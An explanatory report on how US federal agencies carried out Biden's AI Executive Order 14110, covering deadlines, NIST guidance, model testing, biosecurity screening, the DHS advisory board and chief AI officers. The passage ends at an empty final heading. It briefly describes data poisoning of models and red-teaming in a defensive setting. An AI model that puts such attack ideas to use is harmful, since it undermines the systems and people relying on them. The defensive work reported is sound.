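# How US agencies carried out Executive Order 14110: deadlines, deliverables and progress reports

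## What the order required, by when, and of whom

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence", on 30 October 2023. It gave more than 50 federal bodies about 150 tasks, most with deadlines, on subjects ranging from biological weapons and power grids to hiring, housing and visas. Over the following year, agencies wrote guidelines, proposed rules, set up boards and sent reports to the White House, which announced their progress in fact sheets. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

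An executive order is a written instruction from the president, normally to the officials who run the executive branch. The Constitution does not mention such orders and no statute gives the president a general power to issue them, but lawyers and courts accept the power as part of the office (Richards 2021, *Executive Orders*, Congressional Research Service). An order has legal force only if it rests on the president's own constitutional powers or on power delegated by Congress. The president can issue an order without a vote in Congress, and a successor can generally revoke it the same way.

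### Whom the order bound

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders*, executive orders govern officials and agencies and usually affect private individuals only indirectly. Biden's order followed that pattern. Its official text, the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), excludes independent regulators from its definition of "agency". Congress gave these regulators, such as the Federal Trade Commission and the Federal Communications Commission, some independence from the president. Biden could only "encourage" them to act, and they were free to decline.

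The order placed requirements on private companies through the Commerce Department. Biden invoked the Defense Production Act, which gives presidents powers over industry for national defense, and told the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from developers of "dual-use foundation models". The order used this term for powerful general-purpose models that could pose serious risks to security or public safety. Biden also relied on a second statute, on economic emergencies, for planned rules for cloud-computing firms.

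The order's closing provisions limited agencies to acting within existing law and with money Congress had already appropriated. The order also created no right that anyone could enforce in court against the government, so an outside group could not sue under it over a missed deadline. Any pressure to meet the deadlines had to come from the White House, Congress or the public.

### From day counts to dates

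The order states most deadlines as a number of days from signature. Converted to the calendar, with one or two of the tasks due at each point, they look like this:

| Days | Date | Examples of what was due |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 14 December 2023 | Labor Department's request for public input on occupations short of US workers |
| 60 | 29 December 2023 | First meeting of a council on the government's own use of AI |
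| 90 | 28 January 2024 | Reporting duties for developers of powerful models; pilot of a shared computing resource for researchers |
| 120 | 27 February 2024 | Patent office guidance on inventions made with AI |
| 150 | 28 March 2024 | Instructions to agencies on using AI; Treasury report on cybersecurity in finance |
| 180 | 27 April 2024 | Best practices for employers; framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA |
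| 240 | 26 June 2024 | Commerce report on labeling and detecting AI-made content |
| 270 | 26 July 2024 | Guidelines on safe development and testing of AI |
| 365 | 29 October 2024 | Attorney General's report on AI in criminal justice |
| 540 | 22 April 2025 | At least four new National AI Research Institutes |

Other deadlines depended on when an earlier task was finished. Commerce had 240 days to report on ways of labeling AI-made content, then 180 days from that report to write guidance. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that instructs agencies on management and spending, then had another 180 days to tell agencies how to label their own material. These periods add up to 600 days, which probably explains why a Stanford University chart of the deadlines runs to 600 days, while *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO),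 which audits federal agencies for Congress, gives a range of 30 to 540.

Some deadlines were counted from the completion of an earlier task. OMB issued its main instructions on agencies' use of AI on 28 March 2024, 150 days after the order, and so had until 24 September to deal with AI purchasing. The purchasing memorandum is dated 24 September, but at the end of October the White House described it as published "this month". OMB therefore met the deadline only if the date on the memorandum is the one that counts.

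### Counting the requirements

The most detailed count comes from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), whose researchers listed the order's individual tasks in a public spreadsheet, the Stanford tracker. Stanford HAI's *By the Numbers* (2023), published seventeen days after the signing, counts 150 requirements. Of these, 72 percent had a fixed deadline, and the remaining 42 had none. Of the deadlines, 94 percent fell within a year and nearly a fifth within 90 days.

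The Executive Office of the President, which includes OMB and the president's other policy offices, led 25 requirements, 12 of them through the OMB director. Commerce led 24. Another 13 applied to all agencies or to a loosely described group, such as every agency that funds life-sciences research. The most common subject was recruiting AI specialists into government, with 21 requirements. The Stanford researchers pointed out that this was awkward, because agencies needed those specialists to carry out many of the other requirements.

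*Key AI Accomplishments* (White House, 2024) reported that agencies had completed on schedule every action due in the first year, "more than one hundred in all". Stanford's figures put the number of requirements due in that year at about 101 (150 × 0.72 × 0.94), which suggests that the White House was counting roughly the same tasks. Its claim does not cover the other 49 or so requirements, about a third of the order, which either had no deadline or fell due later.

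Stanford divides the 42 tasks without deadlines into "ongoing" ones, which require regular or continuous action, such as OMB's yearly instructions on listing agencies' uses of AI, and "open-ended" ones, which require a result but set no date. Commerce's duty to define which models and computing clusters companies must report was open-ended. Until Commerce did so, Biden's order required companies to report any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, or more than 10<sup>23</sup> if the training data were mainly biological sequences.

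In the section on safety, 90 percent of requirements had deadlines, compared with half in the sections on workers and privacy. Stanford's earlier research on AI orders found that agencies carried out tasks with deadlines at a considerably higher rate than those without, or at least that outsiders could confirm more of them. The difference between sections may therefore have affected how much agencies carried out, though tasks with deadlines are also easier to check.

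GAO and *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress*, a Congressional Research Service report (Harris and Jaikaran, 2024), both put the total at "more than 100", which is consistent with Stanford's count of 150. GAO needed only a rough total because it was auditing a sample: 13 tasks that affected the whole government, were due by the end of March 2024 and had clear deliverables. Stanford wanted a status for every line, so it had to decide where one task ended and the next began. The Stanford HAI spreadsheet has separate rows for the duty to collect reports from model developers and the duty to collect them from owners of large computing clusters, although both appear in one sentence of the order. Three numbered instructions on cloud-computing rules share a row, and the order's eight general principles have a row as an ongoing requirement on all agencies.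 Another careful reader could split the text differently and reach 130 or 170.

### How the verb set the bar

How much an agency had to do by its deadline depended on the verb the order used, and some verbs required very little.

Biden gave Commerce 90 days to "propose regulations" requiring US cloud companies to report foreign customers who train large AI models. A proposed rule is not binding. The agency publishes a draft, takes comments and may then issue a final version, for which the order set no deadline. The White House could therefore mark the task complete on 29 January 2024, even though no cloud company had a duty to report anything yet.

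Agencies told to "submit a report" had to finish a document but often did not have to publish it. Commerce owed its report on AI-made content to two White House officials, and the Department of Homeland Security owed the president a report on AI and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The text is explicit where Biden wanted publication, as when it required Treasury to "issue a public report" on cybersecurity in finance. When the order did not require publication, outsiders mostly had to take the government's word that a report existed.

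The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of Commerce that writes technical standards and guidance, had two tasks due on the same day in July 2024, with quite different requirements for completion. One was "launching an initiative" to create guidance and benchmarks for evaluating what AI systems can do, which NIST could complete before any benchmark existed. The other was to "establish" guidelines for red-teaming, which is structured testing to find flaws and dangerous abilities in a system. That wording naturally suggests a document developers can use, but it is less clear whether a draft is enough. Stanford's researchers had marked NIST's earlier drafts under a neighboring requirement as "in progress". When the July deadline arrived, the government had just released guidelines on the misuse of dual-use models for public comment, and the news site Axios listed them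 among the milestones hit.

The weakest requirement was to "consider" an action. The State Department had to consider new rules on visa renewal, for example, and could comply by considering them and deciding against them. Two of the 13 tasks in GAO's sample were of this type, even though GAO had looked for tasks with clear deliverables.

The order worded a few requirements strictly. The Departments of Defense and Homeland Security each had 180 days to plan, conduct "and complete" a pilot project using AI to find and fix weaknesses in government software. In its report on that deadline, Axios repeated the White House's statement that agencies were meeting all their deadlines and wrote that the Defense Department had "made progress on a pilot". This is a reporter's summary and does not prove that the pilot was unfinished, but progress alone would not have met the order's requirement.

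### Who kept the agencies to the timetable

The order created a White House AI Council to coordinate the work and keep it on schedule. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff for policy, chaired it, and the 28 other named members included most of the cabinet and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Officials told GAO that the council met about every four to six weeks. Reed convened it on 29 January 2024, the day after the first large batch of deadlines, and agencies reported that they had completed all the 90-day actions, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024).

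Agency staff did this work on top of their existing jobs. "We didn't take things off their plate," Ben Buchanan of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy told Axios in April 2024, arguing that AI was changing those jobs anyway. An executive order cannot appropriate money, and this one made its tasks subject to available funds. That may partly explain why so many requirements called for documents and meetings, which existing staff could handle. Stanford's researchers suggested that the deadlines were short partly because much of the work was already under way.

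### Revocation and the review of finished work

The same researchers suggested in November 2023 that the White House might be hurrying because a new president could revoke the order. In July 2024, Axios wrote that if agencies completed most of the order's tasks before a possible Trump administration, that administration "would have a much harder time repealing it".

Repealing the order itself was easy. Trump did it on his first day back in office with Executive Order 14148, which lists Biden's AI order as item (ggg) in a long list of revocations (Federal Register, 2025). The Axios argument makes more sense for the deliverables, which did not vanish with the order. How hard they were to undo depended on their form. The Federation of American Scientists' *What Can President Trump “Undo”?* quotes the Congressional Research Service as saying that a new president can immediately direct agencies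 to withdraw discretionary guidance. A final regulation is harder to undo because an agency must normally go through a new rulemaking to remove it. Hardly any of the order's dated tasks called for a final regulation. Most of what agencies finished was guidance, reports and proposals, which a successor can withdraw or ignore even if they were finished on time.

Trump ordered two reviews of this work. Executive Order 14148 required the heads of the president's domestic and economic policy councils to examine actions taken under all the revoked orders. Three days later, on 23 January 2025, Executive Order 14179 set up a separate review for AI. It required three White House advisers to "immediately review" everything done under Biden's order and identify whatever conflicted with a new policy of sustaining American dominance in AI (Federal Register, 2025). Agency heads then had to suspend, revise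 or rescind the conflicting actions where the law allowed. The order set no end date for the review and did not require anyone to publish the findings.

Trump's Executive Order 14179 gave OMB 60 days to revise two memoranda, one on agencies' use of AI and the other on purchasing it. OMB replaced both on 3 April 2025, ten days late, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The order also required an AI Action Plan, which the White House released in July. While preparing its report, GAO asked to meet officials at OMB and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Both offices declined, though the Office of Science and Technology Policy sent written comments.

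Revocation also ended some tasks before they were due. If the guidelines for checking data holdings came out on the last permitted day, agencies had until 22 January 2025, two days after Trump's order, to check theirs for material that could help someone build weapons. The National Science Foundation had announced two of its four new research institutes by October 2024 and had until April 2025 for the other two. OMB's guidance on labeling the government's own content, the last step in the 600-day sequence, could have come as late as 21 June 2025.

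## Technical guidance, model testing and biosecurity screening

NIST had until 26 July 2024, 270 days after the signing, to write most of the technical guidance the order required. The Energy Department had the same deadline for its plan to test AI models for dangerous abilities. Several other agencies shared tasks on biological and chemical threats, most of which were due earlier.

NIST (2023) began with a notice on 21 December 2023 inviting public comments on managing and testing generative AI (the kind that produces text, images and other content), the risks of AI-made content, and international standards. Many of its questions were basic, such as what skills a red team needs, whether small companies could afford red-teaming, and whether testers should examine a model, a whole system or a particular deployment of it.

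Anyone could send NIST up to 25 pages of comments by 2 February 2024, but NIST refused any submitted with a request for confidentiality. Companies that tested their own models therefore had to describe their methods publicly or leave them out. The notice did not cover secure software development, on which NIST held a workshop in January, according to Stanford HAI. NIST also handled synthetic DNA screening separately.

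### Drafts in April, final versions in July

On 29 April 2024, NIST published four drafts for comment and promised final versions later that year (*Department of Commerce Announces New Actions to Implement President Biden’s Executive Order*). Three of the four were final by the July deadline. On the day of the deadline, NIST also released a new draft on the misuse of powerful models.

| Document | What NIST wanted readers to do | 29 April 2024 | 26 July 2024 |
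|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI profile (AI 600-1) | Identify the risks of generative AI and choose actions to manage them | Draft | Final |
| Secure development profile (SP 800-218A) | Protect models and training data from tampering | Draft | Final |
| Global standards plan (AI 100-5) | Take part in international work on AI standards | Draft | Final |
| Synthetic content report (AI 100-4) | Understand ways to label, trace and detect AI-made content | Draft | No final version published |
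| Misuse guidelines (AI 800-1) | Assess and limit deliberate misuse of powerful models | Not yet released | First draft |

All of this guidance was voluntary. The generative AI profile supplements NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a general guide for organizations that build or use AI. The profile covers 12 risks, including easier cyberattacks, hateful or false content, and "confabulation," when a system presents invented material as fact. It lists just over 200 possible actions for addressing these risks, according to NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces New Guidance, Tools*. Organizations choose the actions that suit their goals and priorities, so two companies could follow the profile in quite different ways.

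The secure development profile has a narrower purpose. NIST already had a guide to writing secure software, but a model can also go wrong if someone interferes with its training data. An attacker might add false examples that cause a model to mistake stop signs for speed-limit signs. NIST therefore recommends checking training data for such "poisoning", as well as for bias, tampering and lack of variety. The profile is for companies that make models or build systems on them, and for organizations that acquire those systems.

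The standards plan was meant for US agencies and others involved in setting technical standards, and NIST wanted people from more countries and disciplines to take part. NIST said the plan fulfilled the order's mandate and promised a further document on what agencies would do over the next 180 days. That period ended on 22 January 2025, two days after the order was revoked. The plan stayed in use. A new edition of *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (Dunietz, Latonero and Roberts, 2025) appeared in April 2025 with only minor editorial changes, and a 2026 NIST report on measuring the effects of AI standards still draws on the plan.

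In April NIST also started a series of challenges to develop ways to distinguish human work from AI output. Stanford HAI treated this as a sign of progress on the required initiative for evaluating AI capabilities. But the order stressed harmful capabilities, and detecting AI-written text does not show whether a model can help someone attack a network.

The July release included one piece of software, Dioptra, which is free to download. A user chooses a type of attack on a model, and Dioptra measures how much the attack worsens the model's performance. NIST presented it as its response to the order's requirement for testing environments and suggested that agencies and smaller businesses could use it to check developers' claims. Dioptra does not address another risk covered by the order, that a model working properly could help an attacker.

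### The misuse guidelines

The AI Safety Institute, a new body within NIST, took on that second problem. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced the institute two days after Biden signed the order. It wrote *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), the draft NIST released on the July deadline. The draft is mainly for the companies that first develop such models.

The draft describes a process that starts before a model exists. A developer lists "threat profiles", each combining a type of attacker, a harmful task and the capabilities that would help with it. For each profile, the developer estimates how much the model would add to what the attacker could already do with other tools. The developer also predicts the new model's capabilities by comparing it with similar models already tested.

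The developer then decides how much risk it will accept. NIST sets no common limit and allows developers to weigh the benefits of a model against its dangers. The later steps are to protect the model from theft, measure the risk, and make sure the risk is under control before release. After release, the developer should collect reports of misuse and respond to them. NIST suggests documents to publish or share at each stage, such as the list of threat profiles and the chosen risk limits, which would let others judge the developer's decisions.

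The institute acknowledged that the available tests were weak. A model may do well on an inexpensive test of a dangerous skill but fail under realistic conditions. Even a real capability may add little danger if an attack also needs equipment or materials that are hard to get. Companies often lack staff with expertise in weapons, and some of the relevant knowledge is closely guarded. There were also few good ways to check whether a company's safeguards would work in practice.

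Biden's order called for guidelines, "including appropriate procedures and processes", that would enable developers to run red-teaming tests. The first draft gives companies a sensible way to organize their work, but it doesn't give enough detail on how to test whether a model would help with cyberattacks.

On 15 January 2025, after comments from over 70 experts, the institute released a second draft of its guidance on managing misuse risk. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* lists the additions, including an appendix on evaluation methods and two long appendices on cybersecurity and on chemical and biological misuse. The institute also put more weight on "marginal risk", meaning the danger a model adds to what is already possible, and adapted the advice for developers who publish their models openly. Trump revoked the order five days later,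 while the draft was open for comment until 15 March.

The delay also mattered for the requirement that developers of powerful models report red-team results to Commerce. The order expected them to base those tests on NIST's guidance once it existed. Until then, they had to report the results of any relevant tests they had run. With only a draft available, a company could reasonably have argued that the interim rule still applied.

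### The report on AI-made content

The fourth April draft covered synthetic content. Commerce's report to the White House on the subject was due on 26 June 2024, and the White House confirmed on 26 July that NIST had submitted it. The public had only the April draft until NIST released *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024) in November. Baker McKenzie's *United States AI Safety Institute Releases Its First Synthetic Content Guidance Report* dates the announcement to 20 November.

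The published report surveys methods for recording where content came from and for detecting signs that a machine made it. Content's origin can be recorded by embedding a watermark in an image or text, or by attaching information about its source. The report also covers ways to stop AI systems from producing child sexual abuse material and intimate images of real people without their consent, such as filtering training data and blocking certain requests.

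NIST did not recommend any single method as a solution. It cautioned that nobody had fully examined how well many of the methods worked, and that most might be years from widespread use on mobile devices. A label can also mislead, because a genuine photograph shown out of context may seem more trustworthy once software has confirmed its origin.

It is unclear whether the November report was the report the order required for the White House or Commerce's follow-up guidance on the same topics. Its scope matches the order's description of the White House report almost word for word. But according to Stanford HAI, NIST had described the April draft as complementary to a "separate report" for the White House. The follow-up guidance was due no later than 23 December 2024, so the November report was early enough to count as that guidance, and its contents would fit.

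### Models with openly available weights

The order also required Commerce to consult the public on the benefits and risks of models whose weights are publicly available, and to send the president a report with recommendations on policy and regulation by 26 July. Weights are the numbers inside a model that determine its output. Anyone who has them can run the model independently and modify it, which helps researchers and small companies but also lets people remove safeguards.

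On the day of the deadline, the White House listed the report among its completed actions, stating that agencies had "prepared and will soon release" it. Commerce only had to deliver the report to the president, but the wording does not make clear whether it had done so.

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, the Commerce Department agency that advises the president on communications policy, published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* on 30 July. The agency drew on hundreds of public comments. It advised against restricting open weights at that point and recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act if they grew.

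### Testing models for dangerous abilities

The Energy Department had the most direct instruction to test models. It runs the national laboratories that maintain the country's nuclear weapons, so it has knowledge that private companies lack. The order's text in the Federal Register (2023) gave it 270 days to develop a plan for evaluation tools and "testbeds" (facilities for rigorous, repeatable testing), and to carry it out as far as the law and the department's budget allowed.

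At a minimum, the department had to develop tools to detect whether a model could produce output that posed a nuclear, biological or chemical threat, helped weapons spread, or endangered critical infrastructure or energy security. The tools had to be able to assess models somewhat more advanced than those already available. The department also had to develop safeguards to reduce these risks, and use existing tools where it could.

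In July the White House reported that the department had "developed and expanded" its testbeds and was using them to examine risks to critical infrastructure, energy security and national security. Researchers were also using them to explore new AI hardware and techniques for protecting privacy. The White House said that by the end of October the department had used its tools to test AI models for risks to nuclear security.

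These statements suggest that the department went beyond writing a plan, at least on nuclear risks, but they offer little evidence about other risks. Neither fact sheet names a model or gives a result, and neither mentions a chemical or biological test, although "national security" could cover both. Secrecy is understandable, since publishing the details of a test for nuclear risks could help the people it was meant to stop, but it also prevents outsiders from judging how thorough the testing was.

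The AI Safety Institute also began testing models. By October 2024 it had agreements with two leading developers to examine major new models before release. That month, a presidential memorandum on national security made the institute the center of the government's work on testing advanced AI. The White House called the memorandum the institute's "formal charter". Until then, the institute's basis had been a Commerce Department decision, because Biden's order had assigned the work to NIST without mentioning an institute.

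In June 2025, after the change of president, Commerce renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and kept it within NIST. Its work still included voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified tests for national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

A year later, Trump gave other agencies the lead in classified testing. His order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to set up a classified process within 60 days for measuring models' cyber abilities. Developers may voluntarily give the government access to the most capable models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners, and the order bars the use of these provisions to create mandatory licensing. NIST has only a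 consulting role, through the Commerce Secretary.

### Biological and chemical risks

The order's tasks on biological and chemical threats ran from assessing the danger to controlling who could buy synthetic DNA and RNA. The deadlines did not allow each step to inform the next.

The Department of Homeland Security had 180 days to assess how AI might help someone develop or make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The order asked the department to consult AI companies and outside experts, consider how AI could help counter such weapons, and recommend how to regulate or oversee the models involved. The department announced on 29 April 2024 that it had completed its report to the president. It published selected findings in a short summary, which Stanford HAI accepted as enough evidence that the department had done the task.

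The order gave the Defense Department 120 days to contract with the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, a private body that advises the government, for a study of AI and biological risks. It set no deadline for the study itself. The subjects included models trained on biological data, the government's own pathogen data, and ways AI could reduce the risks.

The White House reported in March 2024 that the department had signed the contract, but Stanford HAI marked the task as "in progress" because the Academies were still choosing a committee, which was due to hold its first meeting on 14 June. Both positions are defensible, since only the contract had a deadline but its purpose was to produce the study. The Academies published *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* in March 2025, almost a year after the government settled its policy on DNA screening and two months after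 Trump revoked the order.

That policy came from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). Laboratories commonly buy custom-made DNA and RNA from commercial suppliers, and the executive order required OSTP to encourage those suppliers to screen what they sell. The deadline was Saturday 27 April 2024, and OSTP issued its framework on Monday 29 April. Under the framework, suppliers should check whether a purchase contains sequences that could threaten national security and whether the customer is legitimate.

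NIST had to start working with the industry on technical standards for screening, "informed by" OSTP's framework. It announced a two-year agreement with the nonprofit Engineering Biology Research Consortium on 16 February, more than two months before OSTP issued the framework. The order only required NIST to "initiate an effort" by April, so starting the work was enough to meet the deadline.

OSTP's framework relied on conditions attached to federal research funding and did not itself require suppliers to screen orders. Agencies that fund life-sciences research had 180 days from the framework's release, until 26 October 2024, to require funding recipients to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from suppliers that follow the framework. A supplier could confirm that it did so with a signed statement. The requirement would have applied to universities and companies with federal grants, but a laboratory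 using only private money could still buy from any supplier.

In April 2024 the White House announced that agencies would require grantees to use suppliers that screen "starting 180 days after the framework is announced", which meant late October. On 30 October it said the requirement would start in 2025. Agencies may still have met the order's deadline, because the order required them to "establish" the requirement by 26 October and set no date for purchases to comply. Homeland Security, which had until the same date to develop a way of testing suppliers' screening, had produced an "initial framework with principles".

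On 5 May 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14292, on the safety of biological research. It gave OSTP 90 days to revise or replace the 2024 framework and required funding agencies to make grantees follow the new version. OSTP missed the 3 August 2025 deadline, which left grantees without a settled standard for choosing suppliers.

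## New advisers and officials: the Homeland Security board and chief AI officers

The order scheduled its work on critical infrastructure so that each step could build on the last. Critical infrastructure covers 16 sectors, such as energy, finance and transport, whose failure would endanger the country. The federal agencies responsible for these sectors had 90 days to assess how AI might expose the sectors to accidents or attacks. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) then had until day 180 to write safety guidelines for the companies and public bodies that run the infrastructure. The president's national security adviser and the director of OMB had to coordinate steps toward making the guidelines mandatory within 240 days of their completion.

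### Infrastructure risks

Nine agencies submitted 17 assessments in January 2024, one for each sector and one for a subsector. The Energy Department published a summary of its findings in April, but Stanford's researchers could find little about the others. GAO's *DHS Needs to Improve Risk Assessment Guidance for Critical Infrastructure Sectors* (2024), the best evidence of the assessments' quality, compares all 17 with six steps that GAO considers basic to assessing risk.

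| Step | Assessments that fully completed it (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Explain the method | 15 |
| Identify uses of AI in the sector | 17 |
| Identify the risks, including how likely they are | 0 |
| Evaluate the level of risk | 0 |
| Identify precautions | 16 |
| Match precautions to risks | 0 |

The agencies listed uses and precautions well but did not rank the risks. Only one assessment covered how likely its risks were. The level of a risk depends on both its likelihood and the harm it would do, so the agencies could not show which risks most needed attention. One assessment mentioned "multiple strategies" for keeping networks reliable without naming any. GAO did not identify the sectors, because the information could be sensitive.

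Agencies told GAO that 90 days was too short and that they had little data on how their sectors used AI. Most had also followed a DHS template that did not cover likelihood, level of risk or whether precautions matched the risks, so an agency could complete it and still fall short of GAO's standard. The agencies did meet the order's requirements, which were only to assess "potential risks" and consider ways to reduce them.

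DHS released its guidelines on 26 April 2024, a day before the deadline. Its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had combined the assessments and grouped the dangers into three types: attacks that use AI, attacks on AI systems, and faults in how people design or install those systems. CISA also found that most sectors were using AI for work they had already partly automated. The guidelines gave operators a common list of problems to consider, but the assessments offered little basis for telling a water company or a hospital which to tackle first.

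It is unclear whether the White House took the last step, due on 22 December 2024. Stanford HAI's tracker leaves the task's status blank, but the researchers had stopped updating it in June. Four days before the deadline, GAO still described the guidelines as something owners and operators "can follow". The order required officials to coordinate work on a mandate, but it set no date for a binding rule, so they could have complied through private meetings. Trump revoked the order 29 days after the deadline.

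The assessments were supposed to be annual, with the second round due at the end of January 2025. CISA improved its template in August 2024, but the template still did not fully cover likelihood. DHS accepted GAO's recommendation to fix this and promised new guidance by 31 March 2025, too late for the second round. In February 2026 the recommendation was still open, and DHS had moved its completion date to 31 March 2027. According to GAO, DHS attributed the delay to a wider review of infrastructure policy that Trump ordered in March 2025.

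### The AI Safety and Security Board

The order also told DHS to set up an AI Safety and Security Board to advise on infrastructure, but set no deadline. DHS announced the board on 26 April 2024, the same day as the guidelines. Its 22 members included executives of software and hardware companies, infrastructure operators, public officials, civil rights leaders and academics. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and AMD joined, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI, Google, Microsoft CEOs appointed to new federal AI advisory board*. Fei-Fei Li, a co-director of Stanford HAI, was also a member. HAI disclosed this connection in its tracker, which marked the creation of the board as "implemented".

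Some experts worried about conflicts of interest, according to Medial's *Critics question tech-heavy lineup of new Homeland Security AI safety board*. The concern is understandable, since several members ran companies that sold AI or the chips it needs, and the board was to advise on how power companies and banks should use AI.

DHS justified the board's membership by its breadth. In *Establishment of the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board* (2024), the department promised a balanced group with varied expertise and limited the board to giving advice. Homeland Security Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas was its nonvoting chair and could appoint up to 35 members for two-year terms.

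Two other provisions in the same notice strengthen the critics' case. Members served as representatives of outside interests rather than as special government employees, who are subject to federal conflict-of-interest law. Mayorkas also exempted the board from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which normally requires advisory committees to meet in public and open their records. DHS cited the sensitivity of the subject, but the exemption made the companies' influence harder to judge.

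By the end of October 2024 the board had met three times to work on recommendations, according to the White House. In November DHS published the resulting "Roles and Responsibilities Framework," which proposes responsibilities for cloud and computing providers, AI developers, infrastructure operators, civil society and the public sector. Security Today's *DHS Releases Framework for Safe, Secure Deployment of AI in Critical Infrastructure* (2024) describes the framework as a resource "developed by and for" the organizations it covers.

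All of these responsibilities are voluntary, and the companies on the board helped write their own. Mayorkas said it was up to companies to adopt them, according to Federal News Network's *DHS unveils ‘practical’ AI responsibilities for critical infrastructure*. CISA officials told GAO that the framework covers how much harm a failure could do but, like the earlier template, not how likely a failure is.

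On 20 January 2025, the day Trump revoked the order, acting Homeland Security Secretary Benjamine Huffman ended all memberships on the department's advisory committees, including the board, which had lasted less than nine months.

### Chief AI officers and the rules they enforced

Biden's order required each agency to appoint a chief AI officer and left OMB to define the job. OMB's director, Shalanda Young, did so on 28 March 2024 in *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a memorandum known by its number, M-24-10. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (2025), a law-journal article, classes such documents as "intermediate instruments", which turn broad principles into procedures officials can follow.

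The memorandum applied to more agencies than the order did. OMB relied partly on earlier acts of Congress that count independent regulators as agencies, so the Federal Trade Commission also had to appoint a chief AI officer.

Agencies had 60 days, until 27 May 2024, to choose their chief AI officers. The officers were to advise the head of the agency, promote useful applications of AI, keep a yearly public list of them and manage their risks. At the 24 major agencies covered by a 1990 law on financial management, the officer had to hold a senior executive post or its equivalent. An agency could give the job to an existing official, such as its chief information officer, if that person had significant expertise in AI.

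The major agencies also had to set up AI governance boards within the same 60 days. The deputy secretary chaired each board, with the chief AI officer as vice-chair, and the full board had to meet at least twice a year. OMB wanted the boards to include officials responsible for privacy, civil rights, purchasing and budgets as well as technical staff.

The strictest part of M-24-10 concerned AI that affected people's rights or safety. It covered systems whose output was a principal basis for a decision or action, such as refusing someone a benefit or controlling part of a water system. By 1 December 2024, agencies had to put minimum safeguards in place for each such use or stop using the AI. They had to:

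- weigh the expected benefits against the risks in writing;
- test the system in realistic conditions;
- have someone outside the development team review it;
- monitor it and train the staff who operated it.

Systems affecting rights needed further safeguards. Agencies had to check whether a system worked less well for some demographic groups and consult the communities it affected. They had to tell people when AI had contributed to a decision against them. Where practicable, they had to offer a human review and a way to opt out of the AI.

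Agencies had several ways around the December deadline. OMB could extend it by up to a year for a particular use of AI. A chief AI officer could also waive a safeguard that would increase overall risk or create an "unacceptable impediment" to critical operations. This gave the officers conflicting roles, since they were responsible for promoting AI in their agencies and could also excuse it from the rules. OMB tried to limit the problem by requiring officers to report each waiver within 30 days and publish a summary.

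### What Stanford found

Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (2025) looked for evidence of how 266 federal agencies had carried out the new duties, using only information that was public by 20 October 2024.

Researchers found publicly named chief AI officers at 80 of 266 agencies, or 30 percent. Among the 24 major agencies and 11 other large independent ones, the figure was 94 percent. The other 186 agencies may have appointed officers without naming them publicly, because M-24-10 required agencies to give the name only to OMB.

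Of the chief AI officers agencies had named, 89 percent already held another post. Only one agency had brought in someone from outside government. Just over half of the officers had identifiable experience working in technology outside government, and only a minority of those seemed to have worked mainly on AI. Giving the job to a chief information officer was quick and within the rules, but it meant most agencies had added AI to the work of a busy official.

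About two-thirds of agencies did not ask Congress for money specifically for AI in their 2025 budget requests, although the researchers noted that uncertainty about the budget may have played a part. Those that did ask requested an average of $270,000 to run the chief AI officer's office. The Defense Department proposed far more, $435 million, for its chief digital and AI officer.

Agencies also had until 24 September 2024 to publish either a plan for complying with M-24-10 or a written statement that they did not use AI covered by it and did not expect to. Nineteen of the 24 major agencies published their plans on time, and the other five followed within weeks. Three of the 11 large independent agencies met the deadline, and three more were a few weeks late. By October, 30 of these 35 agencies, or 86 percent, had complied.

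Stanford's researchers contrasted this with a 2019 executive order, under which only 12 percent of the agencies covered had published AI plans. The improvement is real, but the two percentages measure somewhat different things. The 86 percent figure excludes small agencies and counts statements that an agency had no AI to report. Across all 266 agencies, only 55 had published either document. M-24-10 required agencies to post these documents publicly, so a missing document is better evidence of failure than a missing officer's name.

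The plans varied in quality. Of the 42 agencies that filed one, 37 mentioned an internal body to oversee AI. Twenty-five were writing guidance on generative AI, but only 14 mentioned safeguards for it and nine explained how those safeguards worked. Two-thirds described obstacles to using AI responsibly, most often a lack of resources, expertise or technical infrastructure.

The study's data ended six weeks before the deadline for the most important requirement, that agencies have the safeguards in place. The study therefore shows who was in charge and what they planned, but not whether anyone had made a risky system safer.

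### Hiring

The order also started a recruitment drive, the "AI Talent Surge", to supply the expertise that agencies lacked. According to White House fact sheets, agencies had hired more than 150 people by April 2024, more than 200 by July and more than 250 by October. More than 30 of them had joined a new AI Corps at DHS. The Office of Personnel Management gave agencies new powers to hire AI staff quickly and helped run three career fairs, which attracted over 3,000 job seekers, according to the White House.

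Those totals may include more than engineers. M-24-10 defines "AI and AI-enabling roles" broadly enough to cover lawyers, contracting officials and human resources specialists, whom an agency might need when buying or supervising AI. Even if all 250 were technical experts, there would have been about one per agency in Stanford's study.

### The replacement memorandum

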